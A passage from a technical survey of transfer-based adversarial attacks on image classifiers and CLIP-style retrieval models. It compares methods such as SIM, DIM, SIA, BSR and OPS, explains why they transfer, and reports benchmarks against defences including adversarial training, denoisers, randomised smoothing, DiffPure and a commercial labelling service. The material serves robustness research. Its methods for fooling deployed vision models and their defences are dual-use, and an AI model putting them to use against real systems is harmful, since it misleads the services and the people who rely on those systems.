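$$r \, \lVert g_v \rVert \cos\theta - \frac{\beta}{2} r^2$$

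The first term is the increase in the victim's loss if that loss is linear, and the second is the most that curvature can reduce that increase. With $r = 1$, $\lVert g_v \rVert = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, a cosine of 0.5 guarantees an increase of at least 0.5, but a cosine of 0.1 guarantees no increase because the bound is −0.3.

For real attacks, this is more a guide than a guarantee. The gradients of ReLU networks can jump, so strictly speaking no finite β exists. The curvature term can also be large, because it grows with the square of the perturbation's length. The usual budget allows a change of 16 out of 255 in every value of a 299-by-299 colour image, which gives a length of about 32 when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

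In this calculation, transforming the image changes $g_s$ but nothing about the victim, so for a step of a given length it can help only by bringing the surrogate's direction closer to the victim's. The explanations below differ on why averaging over transformed copies would do that.

### Copies as substitute models

If the model-augmentation idea behind SIM is right, averaging over copies of the input should cancel the peculiarities of individual models, as an ensemble does. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (2023) extends this idea and describes its attack as equivalent to attacking infinitely many substitute models with augmented inputs.

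Fan and colleagues offer a Bayesian version in which the image varies instead of the model. An ordinary attack finds the perturbation δ that works best on one image. Theirs averages over images $x'$ drawn from a distribution $q$ around the original:

$$\min_{\delta} \int p(y \mid x' + \delta) \, q(x') \, dx'$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the surrogate assigns to the correct label. Fan and colleagues assume that $q$ is uniform over images that look nearly the same and have a similar loss, and they estimate the integral from dozens of samples. They regard DIM, TIM, SIM and Admix as different choices of $q$. The formula fits these methods only loosely, because it adds δ to an already transformed image, whereas SIM dims the image and the perturbation together. The theory also provides no basis for preferring one $q$ over another, since MaskBlock, DIM and SIM all meet its conditions despite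 their different success rates.

Adding surrogate models still helps considerably when an attack uses transformed copies of the image, so the copies do not fully replace real models. In tests by Kunyu Wang and colleagues, BSR fooled an adversarially trained Inception-v3 78.7% of the time with its best single surrogate, a 101-layer ResNet, and 92.4% of the time with four surrogates. More copies would probably not have closed this gap, because BSR's success from a single surrogate levelled off at about 20 copies. The copies apparently share errors that only a different network can correct.

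### Variety, as long as the picture stays recognisable

SIA rests on the expectation that more varied copies of an image make attacks transfer better, until the copies lose their meaning. *The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of this idea. It covers 46 training augmentations, from blurring and rotation to artificial snow, along with the transformations from earlier attacks.

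They compared two ways of combining these augmentations. In serial composition, the attack applies them one after another to each image. In parallel composition, it applies each augmentation to separate copies of the original image and averages the gradients from all the copies. For example, serial composition might produce a copy that is grey, sharpened and partly covered, while parallel composition would produce one grey copy, one sharpened copy and one partly covered copy.

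With the same augmentations and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, parallel composition averaged a success rate of 88.9%, compared with 26.1% for serial composition. Inception-v3 correctly classified 82.4% of the parallel copies but only 21.0% of the serial ones. BSR's results show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Larger rotations helped up to 24 degrees but hurt beyond that.

Yun and colleagues also tested all 128 combinations of seven components. One component, DST, combines DIM's resizing, SIM's dimming and TIM's blur. They compared every pair of combinations that differed by a single component. Adding a component nearly always improved transfer or left it unchanged. Only sharpening and a style transfer that repainted photographs to look like a Picasso self-portrait sometimes made it worse.

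A genetic search over 48 techniques then found a combination of 33, called UltComb-Gen. Averaged across all surrogates, it fooled adversarially trained models 91.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the best earlier attack in the comparison. The team chose the 33 techniques for their success against these same models, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, so the result may be somewhat inflated. But UltComb-Gen also did best on CIFAR-10, with different networks.

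The benefit of greyscale is harder to explain by variety, because removing the colour from an image always has the same result and so adds no randomness. Yet when Yun and colleagues added ten augmentations to DST one at a time, greyscale helped most, raising the average success rate from 81.8% to 87.0%. Random colour changes raised it to 85.9%, and AutoAugment's much more elaborate changes raised it to only 82.9%. One well-chosen change can evidently help more than many different ones, and variety doesn't indicate which change that will be.

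CutMix, which replaces a large part of the image with a piece of another photograph, lowered the rate to 54.0%, consistent with the limit on recognisability. CutOut, which covers a region with black, raised it to 84.1%, so hiding part of an image can help. MaskBlock's weak results may be due more to how it masks than to masking itself.

### Less noise in the gradient

SIA's authors credit averaging with reducing the noise in the gradient, but copies from one surrogate may share some of their errors. If the errors in the copies' gradients have variance $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the variance of their average is

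$$v \left( \rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{N} \right)$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, five copies reduce the variance to 36% of its original value, 20 copies to 24% and 100 copies to about 21%. This matches the levelling-off at about 20 copies in both SIA and BSR. The remaining variance, $\rho v$, comes from error that all copies share because they come from one surrogate, so a second surrogate could reduce it.

This explains why 20 random copies work better than one, but not why transforming the image helps in the first place. An attack that uses only the unaltered image has no transformation noise, yet it transfers worst.

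Yun and colleagues have a theory that goes further. They point out that a surrogate's gradient can change sharply over short distances because of peculiarities in that model, and they argue that augmentation smooths these changes out. Their theorems cover the case of added Gaussian noise. Suppose the surrogate's gradient never has a length above $C$. Averaging it over noise with standard deviation σ gives a new gradient, $\hat{f}$, that changes slowly from one image to the next:

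$$\lVert \hat{f}(x) - \hat{f}(x') \rVert \le \frac{C}{\sigma} \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \; \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

More noise makes the gradient smoother. The published version has $\sigma^2$ in the denominator, but evaluating the integral in the proof gives $\sigma$. A third theorem extends the result to other kinds of noise whose probability density has no sharp changes. Its printed condition puts the absolute value outside an integral whose positive and negative parts cancel, but the proof works only if the absolute value is inside.

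The theorems establish that the gradient becomes smoother, but they do not involve a victim model. The idea that a smoother gradient improves transfer is an intuition that the team tested separately. The theorems also cover only added noise, which excludes dimming and greyscale, and Yun and colleagues say they cannot confirm that all their augmentations meet the conditions.

Their test measured how similar the gradients were from one step of an attack to the next. Attacks with more similar gradients tended to transfer better. However, DST with added Gaussian noise had the most similar gradients but transferred slightly worse than UltComb-Base, the best of the 128 combinations searched. It also used 165 copies per step, compared with 30 for UltComb-Base. Smoother gradients therefore seem to help, but they cannot fully explain why some attacks transfer better.

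### Flatter regions of the loss

Another explanation concerns where the attack ends up. An adversarial example on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may fail on a victim whose loss has a slightly different shape, while one on a broad plateau has more room for error. Averaging over nearby images favours plateaus. For small random noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value, the average loss is approximately

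$$\mathbb{E}\, J(x + \xi, y) \approx J(x, y) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \operatorname{tr} H$$

where $\operatorname{tr} H$ adds up the second derivatives of the loss, one for each pixel value. At a peak these are negative, and the sharper the peak, the more negative they are. For instance, take a sharp peak with a loss of 5 and a sum of −4, and a flatter one with a loss of 4.5 and a sum of −0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, the averages are 3 and 4.25, so an attack that maximises the average prefers the flatter peak even though its loss is lower.

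The best support for the flatness explanation comes from attacks that search for flat regions directly, without transforming the image. MEF, one such attack, samples points near the current image to find where the perturbation works worst. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, it scored higher than every transformation attack except OPS. But GNP, which seeks flat regions by penalising steep gradients, scored only about five percentage points higher than plain MI-FGSM, so attacks designed to find flat regions may not find them.

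The formula also assumes small changes, but the best-known transformations make large ones. SIM's half-intensity copy lowers a pixel value of 200 by 100, more than six times the usual perturbation budget, and SIA turns parts of the image upside down. Even if the loss is flat around the adversarial image, we still know little about the loss that far away. Gaussian noise fits the formula much better than these transformations, but Yun and colleagues' results suggest that it is not the best choice for an attack.

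### Attention to the same parts of the image

The BSR paper explains transfer in terms of the image regions that models rely on. It uses Grad-CAM, which combines a network's features and gradients into a heatmap of the areas that contributed most to its answer. For adversarial examples from earlier attacks, the surrogate's heatmaps looked different from the victim's. The paper proposes computing the perturbation on copies that shift the surrogate's attention between regions, so that the perturbation no longer depends on one particular heatmap.

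Shuffling the blocks changed the heatmaps, even after the researchers put the pieces of the map back in order. Of all the grid sizes they tried, transfer was poorest when they rotated the whole image without dividing it, which they say barely changes the heatmap. These results fit the explanation, but they also fit others. For example, rotating a whole image produces less variation than shuffling and rotating four blocks, and this could also account for the poorer transfer. The heatmap evidence consists of example images, so it cannot show how strongly similarity in attention correlates with attack success.

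Dimming and greyscale are a problem for the attention explanation because they leave every object in place and should do little to shift a model's attention, yet both improve transfer. When Kunyu Wang and colleagues added SIM's dimming to BSR, the attack success rate on the adversarially trained Inception-v3 rose from 55.0% to 84.3%. If shifting attention were the main mechanism, BSR alone should have provided most of the benefit.

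### More gradients

Later attacks may succeed partly because they calculate more gradients, since SIA and BSR both improve with extra copies up to a point. Combining BSR with SIM raises the number of gradients per step from 20 to 100 if the attack dims each copy in five ways. The dimming itself probably contributed most of the improvement from that combination, because BSR alone had already stopped improving at about 20 copies.

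The table gives a broader comparison using Yun and colleagues' results, averaged over all their surrogates. Admix-DT adds random resizing and TIM's blur to Admix, and VMI-DST adds a correction to DST based on the gradients at random nearby images.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Success on ordinary models | Success on adversarially trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DST | 5 | 82.1% | 77.4% |
| DST with greyscale | 10 | 86.2% | 83.1% |
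| Admix-DT | 15 | 79.7% | 78.2% |
| UltComb-Base | 30 | 89.6% | 85.3% |
| VMI-DST | 105 | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| UltComb-Gen | 165 | 92.6% | 91.8% |

The attack that uses the most computation is the strongest, but among the others, more computation does not always make an attack stronger. DST with greyscale beats VMI-DST on both kinds of victim with less than a tenth of the gradients. Yun and colleagues also gave the earlier attacks more copies, which slowed them down and hardly improved their transfer. UltComb-Gen transferred about as well with a sample of 30 of its 165 copies, and the time to make one adversarial image fell from 40.3 seconds to 5.5.

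## Independent comparisons between attacks, and tests against defences

The inventors of an attack usually decide which rivals to test it against, how many copies each attack gets and which models to attack. Two large studies reran many of the attacks under common settings. In one, recent attacks took most of the top places. In the other, DIM, one of the oldest transformations, did better than its successors when all of them used the same number of copies.

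### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues use 1,000 ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels and a single surrogate, ResNet-50. Every untargeted attack runs for ten steps with ε = 16/255, and the transformation attacks build on MI-FGSM unless they have their own update rule. The attacks are tested on eight undefended models (ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks and four transformers) and five models with defences.

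The published averages cover all 13 models, including the surrogate, which nearly every iterative attack fools almost every time. The two right-hand columns of this table leave the surrogate out and separate undefended from defended victims:

| Attack | Published average | Seven undefended victims | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| SIM | 47.9% | 48.5% | 36.5% |
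| DIM | 49.6% | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| DEM | 68.1% | 76.4% | 50.2% |
| SIA | 71.1% | 81.0% | 51.7% |
| BSR | 74.0% | 84.5% | 54.3% |
| L2T | 76.4% | 85.5% | 59.2% |
| MEF | 77.5% | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| OPS | 91.2% | 96.5% | 82.0% |

MEF, which searches for flat regions, is the best of the methods that change only the gradient calculation. Including the surrogate model in the average inflates the scores of weak attacks most, adding six points for I-FGSM but less than one for OPS.

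The benchmark is not fully independent, because its lead author, Xiaosen Wang, also devised SIA and helped to devise Admix and BSR. However, his attacks did not rank first. Among 19 transformation attacks, BSR finished fourth and SIA sixth. The benchmark uses the same budget and number of steps as the SIA paper, which may help SIA a little, but these are also the usual settings in this field.

DEM, from 2020, beat seven of the attacks that the benchmark lists after it, including Admix and US-MM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to authors omitting relevant earlier attacks from their comparisons. They found the same problem among gradient-based attacks.

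Attacks can also score highly without transforming the image. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely, averaged 86.4%, second only to OPS. Wang and colleagues advise against ranking different kinds of attack against each other, since an attacker can combine them.

The ranking changes for targeted attacks, which the benchmark runs for 300 steps. L2T averaged 56.6%, OPS 37.7% and BSR 23.6%, again with the surrogate included; SIA was not in this test. Unexpectedly, OPS produced the chosen label for 45.2% of images on an adversarially trained model but for only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. BSR, as one would expect, did better on VGG-16 (27.2%) than on the adversarially trained model (0.0%). Wang and colleagues conclude that all these targeted attacks have limited effect on defences. On four of the five defences, that is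 true of every attack except OPS, as none of the others reached 3%. On the fifth, a denoiser called HGD, L2T produced the chosen label for 86.8% of images and OPS for 70.0%.

### Five attacks with equal numbers of copies

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) evaluated 23 attacks in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* and compared similar ones under equal settings. Their transformation group consists of DIM, TIM, SIM, Admix and variance tuning (VT), which uses gradients at randomly perturbed versions of the image. The group does not include DEM, SSA or SIA, although they cite the SIA paper.

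They selected 5,000 images that four convolutional networks, including the surrogate, all classified correctly. Each attack used five copies per step for 50 steps. These are the success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, next to a baseline, projected gradient descent (PGD), which is essentially I-FGSM with a random starting point:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | Vision transformer |
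|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| Admix | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |
| SIM | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| VT | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| TIM | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| DIM | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |

DIM, the oldest of the five transformations, comes first on every victim, and Admix, the newest, comes last. Three other surrogates gave similar patterns.

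Unequal numbers of copies can reverse the ranking of two attacks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, VT with 20 copies reached 68.6% and DIM with one copy reached 65.4%, but DIM with 20 copies reached 76.5%. Averaging over copies makes the gradient less noisy, and only VT had that benefit in the first comparison, so the result reflected the averaging as well as the transformation.

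Zhao and colleagues attribute DIM's lead to more diverse copies. They measured how much each transformation changed the score of the model's top category and got 0.23 for DIM, 0.0017 for TIM, 0.00039 for SIM, 0.000091 for VT and −0.035 for Admix. This is a weak measure of diversity because increases and decreases can cancel out, so a transformation that changed the score on every copy could still measure as zero. TIM also came close to DIM's success rates with less than a hundredth of DIM's measured diversity, and VT beat SIM despite a lower value.

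The attacks in this comparison also differ slightly from the originals. Zhao and colleagues gave each attack only its core technique, so SIM had no momentum or look-ahead step. It scaled its copies by factors between 0.1 and 1 instead of repeatedly halving them. TIM actually shifted the image, by up to two pixels, instead of using a blur. Admix presumably lost its dimmed copies, which contribute much of its usual success, so its last place reflects the effect of mixing in a second photograph more than the performance of the full method.

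### How far the two studies disagree

Wang and colleagues' benchmark also has DIM slightly ahead of SIM, although DIM normally uses one copy of the image per step and SIM uses five. SIM was ahead in earlier tests with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, in one case by a wide margin, so the choice of surrogate may affect the ranking.

The two studies disagree about Admix, which beats DIM by seven points in the benchmark but loses to it by 10 to 16 points in Zhao and colleagues' test. With its usual settings, Admix calculates 15 gradients per step and DIM calculates one, so the difference in computation could account for much of the disagreement. The studies also disagree about TIM, probably because they use different versions of it. The benchmark's version uses a blur and barely improves on MI-FGSM, while the version in Zhao and colleagues' test actually shifts the images and does nearly as well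 as resizing.

The benchmark offers some support for Zhao and colleagues' view of resizing. DEM, which resizes the image over a wider range than DIM, beat Admix by 11.5 points using a third as many copies, and came within a point of SSA, which uses 20 copies.

The finding that DIM beats "all" its successors covers only the four that Zhao and colleagues tested, all published by 2021, so it doesn't show that DIM would beat SIA, BSR or OPS. In the benchmark, SIA leads DEM by 4.6 points on undefended victim models but uses four times as many copies. A direct test would run SIA and DIM with 20 copies each, the same update rule and the same number of steps.

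The number of steps affects comparisons because some attacks need more steps than others to reach their best results. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks based only on momentum levelled off within ten steps and sometimes got worse after that, while transformation attacks without momentum needed more. They therefore ran the transformation attacks for 50 steps with five copies per step. This requires 250 gradients per image, compared with 200 for SIA at its usual settings and ten for DIM. Adding momentum to the transformation attacks left the ranking largely unchanged.

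Success rates from the two studies are not directly comparable. DIM fooled VGG-16 71.0% of the time in the benchmark and the closely related VGG-19 99.1% of the time in the other study. The extra steps and copies probably explain part of this gap, but the surrogates may differ too. According to Wang and colleagues, the newer downloadable ResNet weights were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust. Two papers that both name ResNet-50 as the surrogate could therefore have used different weights.

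Small gaps in either study deserve caution. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the randomised attacks five times on 1,000 images, the standard deviation was as high as 1.3 percentage points. The choice of images adds further uncertainty. For a success rate of 50% on 1,000 images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. Testing both attacks on the same images makes a comparison more precise than this, but a difference of one or two points on one victim still means little.

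### How the defences work

In adversarial training, a model also learns from adversarial examples. One version computes these examples during training with a strong iterative attack on the model itself. Another, ensemble adversarial training, adds perturbations made on other models to defend specifically against transfer attacks. Both require more computation during training.

Denoising defences put a second network in front of the unmodified classifier to remove the perturbation. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) learns to produce images whose features in the classifier's deep layers match those of the clean images. The neural representation purifier (NRP) learns from perturbations that distort a network's features.

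Randomised smoothing (RS) adds different random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. It comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies, more than half, fall into the winning category, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, $R$ is about 1.16, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

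That is a very small radius for these attacks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 1 out of 255 gives a perturbation of length 1.5. The usual budget of 16 allows a length of up to 24. An attack that fools a smoothed classifier at this budget does not break the guarantee, which does not cover perturbations that large.

Diffusion purification (DiffPure) adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The added noise is supposed to drown out the adversarial perturbation, so that the reconstruction keeps the original content without it.

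Simpler filters gave almost no protection in Zhao and colleagues' tests. DIM succeeded 100% of the time against reduced colour depth, random pixel changes, and random resizing and padding. But plain PGD also succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, which suggests that the classifier behind these filters was the surrogate itself.

### Errors that no attack caused

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, I-FGSM scores 7.5% against an undefended vision transformer and 39.7% against a model adversarially trained to resist attacks. The second score is probably higher because the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, including labels that would have been wrong without any attack, and adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary photographs. The weakest attacks, whatever their method, all score between 38% and 40% on this model and about 26% on the smoothed one, which suggests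 that these scores mostly reflect ordinary errors.

Zhao and colleagues measured these ordinary errors directly. The second column below gives the share of clean images that each defended model got wrong, and the others give its error rates under attack:

| Defence | No attack | PGD | SIM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 22.2% | 22.1% | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 14.6% | 16.1% |
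| NRP | 9.8% | 78.9% | 72.6% | 81.4% |
| HGD | 2.0% | 84.5% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| PubDef | 4.6% | 48.7% | 70.9% | 85.5% |

Against the adversarially trained model, DIM adds 0.7 points to the ordinary error and SIM adds 0.4, so almost all of their success rate of about 23% is error that occurs without an attack. Against HGD, nearly all of the errors come from the attack. PubDef, a defence designed specifically to stop transfer attacks, trains on adversarial examples from 24 public models. Its developers intended it for a perturbation budget of 4, a quarter of the one in this test.

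A better measure is the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. If $e$ is the error rate on clean images and $a$ is the error rate under attack, and every image that was wrong before stays wrong, this share is

$$\frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

SIA scores 44.0% on the benchmark's adversarially trained model. If I-FGSM's 39.7% is taken as a rough estimate of $e$, SIA turns about 7% of the correctly classified images into errors. Against randomised smoothing, SIA scores 32.1% and I-FGSM 26.2%, which gives a share of 8%. The same calculation gives OPS 35% and 59%, so OPS still leads after accounting for $e$. I-FGSM may itself cause a few errors, which would make all four shares slightly too low.

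This estimate would not work for every defence. I-FGSM scores 42.3% against NRP in the benchmark, but another attack scores only 15.3%, so most of I-FGSM's successes there are probably genuine. Zhao and colleagues also found three attacks that fooled NRP less than 4% of the time, although NRP caused errors on 9.8% of clean images. This may be because NRP, which is trained to remove perturbations, does more damage to images that have none.

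### Different defences stop different perturbations

The benchmark's results for individual defences show how uneven the protection is:

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| TIM | 41.7% | 25.4% | 32.5% | 56.6% | 32.3% |
| SIM | 40.8% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 60.3% | 17.7% |
| SIA | 44.0% | 79.5% | 32.1% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
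| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

SIA beats SIM by a wide margin against the two denoisers, but by a much smaller one against adversarial training and smoothing. TIM is one of the weakest attacks on undefended models, but it beats SIA against DiffPure and matches it against smoothing, and it computes only one gradient per step.

The reason may be that TIM's blur produces coarser perturbations. Zhao and colleagues argue that DiffPure relies on fine-grained noise, so it removes fine-grained perturbations well but leaves broad patterns in place. NRP has the opposite weakness because it was trained on broad patterns. They support this with CDA, an attack that trains a network to generate perturbations, which tend to be broad patterns. It fooled DiffPure 62.0% of the time and NRP 3.9%. One of the momentum attacks, whose perturbations are finer, fooled DiffPure 20.4% of the time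 and NRP 93.3%.

None of the transformation attacks that Zhao and colleagues tested exceeded 19.1% against DiffPure, with 8.3% of that due to ordinary errors, so their conclusion that DiffPure gives "a false sense of security" goes too far for these attacks. The attacks that defeated DiffPure in their study either generated broad patterns or used an adversarially trained surrogate. However, OPS's 88.9% in the benchmark is good evidence that a transformation attack with an ordinary surrogate can defeat it too.

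They also tested a commercial image-labelling service, counting an attack as successful if the top label changed. SIM reached 66%, DIM 65% and Admix 67%, compared with 55% for PGD. With only 100 images per attack, the standard error is nearly five points, so the differences between SIM, DIM and Admix are too small to rank them. A changed top label can also be a mild error, such as a near-synonym of the original.

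### Why the original papers reported higher rates

The defences appear much weaker in the papers that introduced SIM and SIA. Lin and colleagues reported an average success rate of 90.3% against six defences for SI-NI-TI-DIM, which combines SIM and the look-ahead with DIM and TIM. Its rates ranged from 71.4% against randomised smoothing to 96.1% against HGD. *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability* reported that SIA fooled randomised smoothing 78.2% of the time and eight other defences, including HGD and NRP, at least 89.9% of the time.

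Both results came from attacks using several surrogate networks at once, four for Lin and colleagues and eight for the SIA paper. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, SI-NI-TI-DIM had a success rate of 61.5% with Inception-v3 as the only surrogate and 96.0% with four surrogates. The attack and the target model were the same in both cases, so the 34.5-point gain came from the additional surrogates.

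The benchmark also includes MI-FGSM without any input transformation. Increasing the number of surrogates from one to four raised its success rate from 17.9% to 63.0% against the denoiser HGD and from 58.5% to 93.8% against the denoiser NRP. The gains were much smaller against DiffPure (13.3% to 20.6%), smoothing (27.4% to 31.4%) and adversarial training (40.6% to 43.4%), so the extra surrogates alone don't explain the high rates against smoothing.

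Large gains against smoothing apparently require several transformations and several surrogates together. In Lin and colleagues' tests, which used the same four surrogates throughout, MI-FGSM fooled the smoothed classifier 27.1% of the time, TIM and DIM together 50.3%, and the full combination with SIM 71.4%. In the benchmark, TIM, DIM and SIM each stayed below 33% against smoothing when used alone with one surrogate.

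"Adversarially trained" also refers to very different models in these papers. Lin and colleagues attacked models produced by ensemble adversarial training. Plain I-FGSM fooled one of them only 3.6% of the time, so that model made very few ordinary errors on the test images. Nearly all of the 31.6% success rate they reported for SI-NI-FGSM on this model is therefore due to the attack. The adversarially trained model in the benchmark makes many more ordinary errors and resists transfer attacks much better. The SIA paper's rate of at least 89.9% and the benchmark's 44.0% do not contradict each other, because they were measured on different kinds of model.

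### The same budget, different visibility

A budget of 16 limits the largest change to any pixel value but not how many values change by that much. Zhao and colleagues compared the attacks by several measures of image quality. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on $r$, the root-mean-square change per pixel value:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{r}$$

A lower PSNR means a larger change. Solving for $r$ gives the approximate values in the third column:

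| Attack | PSNR | Typical change, out of 16 allowed | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 10.0 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| DIM | 28.0 | 10.2 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| SIM | 27.7 | 10.5 | 0.187 | 51.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 24.9 | 14.6 | 0.290 | 47.6 |

Momentum increases the typical change by nearly half at the same nominal budget. This makes sense because pixel values move back less often. Some of momentum's advantage in transfer may come from using more of the budget. SIM and SIA usually include momentum, so their perturbations are probably more visible in practice than the SIM row indicates.

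The measures of visibility sometimes give different results. DIM is level with PGD on LPIPS, which compares images through a network's features, but its Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, is nearly twice as high. Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealthier attacks tend to transfer less well. That pattern is not clear among the five transformation attacks, since DIM transferred best and was also the least visible on every measure except FID.

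The researchers also asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of adversarial images made from ten photographs. The students rated the images from generative attacks such as CDA lowest. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell from the image alone which of 24 attacks had produced it. It was right 60.4% of the time, compared with about 4% by chance, though it was less accurate at telling the transformation attacks apart.

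### What a fair test has to hold fixed

- **The surrogates.** Both attacks need the same networks with the same downloaded weights, and the same number of them.
- **The computation.** The total number of gradients per image is the number of steps times the number of copies. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps, which reveals whether either attack stopped too early or ran too long.
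- **The update rule.** If only one attack uses momentum, the comparison also measures momentum.
- **The images and victims.** Each victim's error rate on the clean images belongs next to its error rate under attack.
- **The visible change.** Equal values of ε are not enough, so the test should also report at least one measure of how much the image changed overall.
- **The file format.** Several studies test images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files cannot store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPEG files first.

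## Transfer to image-text matching models such as CLIP

A vision-language pre-training (VLP) model scores how well an image and a text fit together, whereas a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. The usual test of a VLP model is retrieval, which means finding the caption that belongs to a photograph, or the reverse. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, tested how well adversarial examples transfer between four such models, apparently for the first time.

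Two of the four models are versions of CLIP, one with a vision transformer as its image encoder (CLIP-ViT) and one with a ResNet-101 (CLIP-CNN). CLIP encodes images and texts separately and ranks candidates by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The other two, ALBEF and TCL, share an architecture that uses a vision transformer for images, but they were trained with different objectives. They use the separate image and text vectors only to shortlist candidates, then rank the shortlist with another encoder that combines image and text.

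### A loss without labels

Since there is no correct label, the attack uses the correct caption instead. Let $f_I(v)$ be the vector for image $v$ and $f_T(t)$ the vector for caption $t$. The loss is the negative of their cosine similarity:

$$J(v, t) = -\frac{f_I(v) \cdot f_T(t)}{\lVert f_I(v) \rVert \, \lVert f_T(t) \rVert}$$

Suppose the caption's vector is (0.8, 0.6) and the image's is (1, 0). Their similarity is 0.8, so the loss is −0.8. If a perturbation changes the image's vector to (0.6, −0.8), the similarity falls to 0 and the loss rises to 0. The attack passes the gradient back through the image encoder to the pixels and updates them as it would against a classifier. It can apply any of the input transformations to the image before the encoder.

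With ALBEF and TCL, an attacker can target the image encoder's output or the combined output. Lu and colleagues tried several versions of both attacks with PGD, changing only the image. On ALBEF itself, the best attack on the image encoder's output succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the best attack on the combined output. For TCL, the rates were 77.9% and 52.1%. Attacking the image encoder's output may work better because the combining encoder, though it makes the final decision, only ranks candidates on the shortlist.

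The attacker can also change the text. Unlike a pixel value, a word can't change by a small amount, so most of these studies use BERT-Attack, which replaces a word with one of several candidates from a language model. Lu and colleagues allowed one replacement per caption and kept the image perturbation within ε = 2, an eighth of the usual limit for classifiers.

### What counts as a successful attack

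In text retrieval, the model searches for the caption of a given image, and in image retrieval it searches for the image that matches a given caption. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the correct item ranked first before the attack and ranks lower afterwards. This excludes queries the model already got wrong, which avoids the problem with ordinary errors in the tests of defended classifiers. Unless noted otherwise, the success rates below are for text retrieval on Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with about five captions each.

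An attack can count as a success by this measure even if the correct caption only drops from first place to second. Lu and colleagues' own attack, with ALBEF as the surrogate, displaced the correct captions from first place on CLIP-ViT 33.4% of the time but pushed them out of the top ten only 9.0% of the time.

Attacks that change both images and captions also assume a powerful attacker. In text retrieval, they require the attacker to alter both the query photograph and the captions stored in the database.

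### Resized copies and several captions

The set-level guidance attack (SGA) is motivated by a failure specific to image-text matching, where a photograph has several correct captions and an adversarial image that no longer matches one may still match another. Lu and colleagues looked at adversarial images from an earlier method, Co-Attack, that matched none of their captions on ALBEF. On TCL, about half of these images matched one of the other correct captions.

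An attack that lowers an image's similarity to one caption can leave its similarity to another unchanged. If an image vector has one caption vector 30 degrees to its left and another 30 degrees to its right, its cosine similarity to each is 0.87. An attack on the left caption alone could turn the image 60 degrees to the right, which lowers that similarity to 0. The image is then 30 degrees to the other side of the right caption, so their similarity is still 0.87. If the attack turns the image 60 degrees upwards instead, both similarities fall to 0.43.

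SGA therefore moves the image away from all its captions at once. It first changes a word in each caption to make it less similar to the clean image. It then computes the adversarial image using these changed captions $t'_i$ and several resized copies of the image:

$$\max_{v'} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{s \in S} \cos\big(f_I(g(v', s)), f_T(t'_i)\big)$$

Here $g(v', s)$ resizes the current image by a factor $s$, and the five factors range from 0.5 to 1.5. With five captions, the sum contains 25 similarities, but each step needs only five passes through the image encoder because the captions stay fixed. Finally, SGA changes the caption again to move it away from the finished image.

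The published algorithm resizes the clean image once, before the loop begins. The perturbation would then have no effect on the loss, so the formula must be the correct version. SGA also adds a little random noise to each copy.

Lu and colleagues justify the resized copies by the "scale-invariant property" that Lin and colleagues had reported for SIM. That property concerns intensity, so it says nothing about resizing. The support for resizing comes from the results, here from ALBEF to TCL:

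| Image sizes | Captions | Success on TCL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 34.0% |
| 3 | 5 | 44.6% |
| 5 | 5 | 45.9% |
| 7 | 5 | 44.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 40.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 45.5% |

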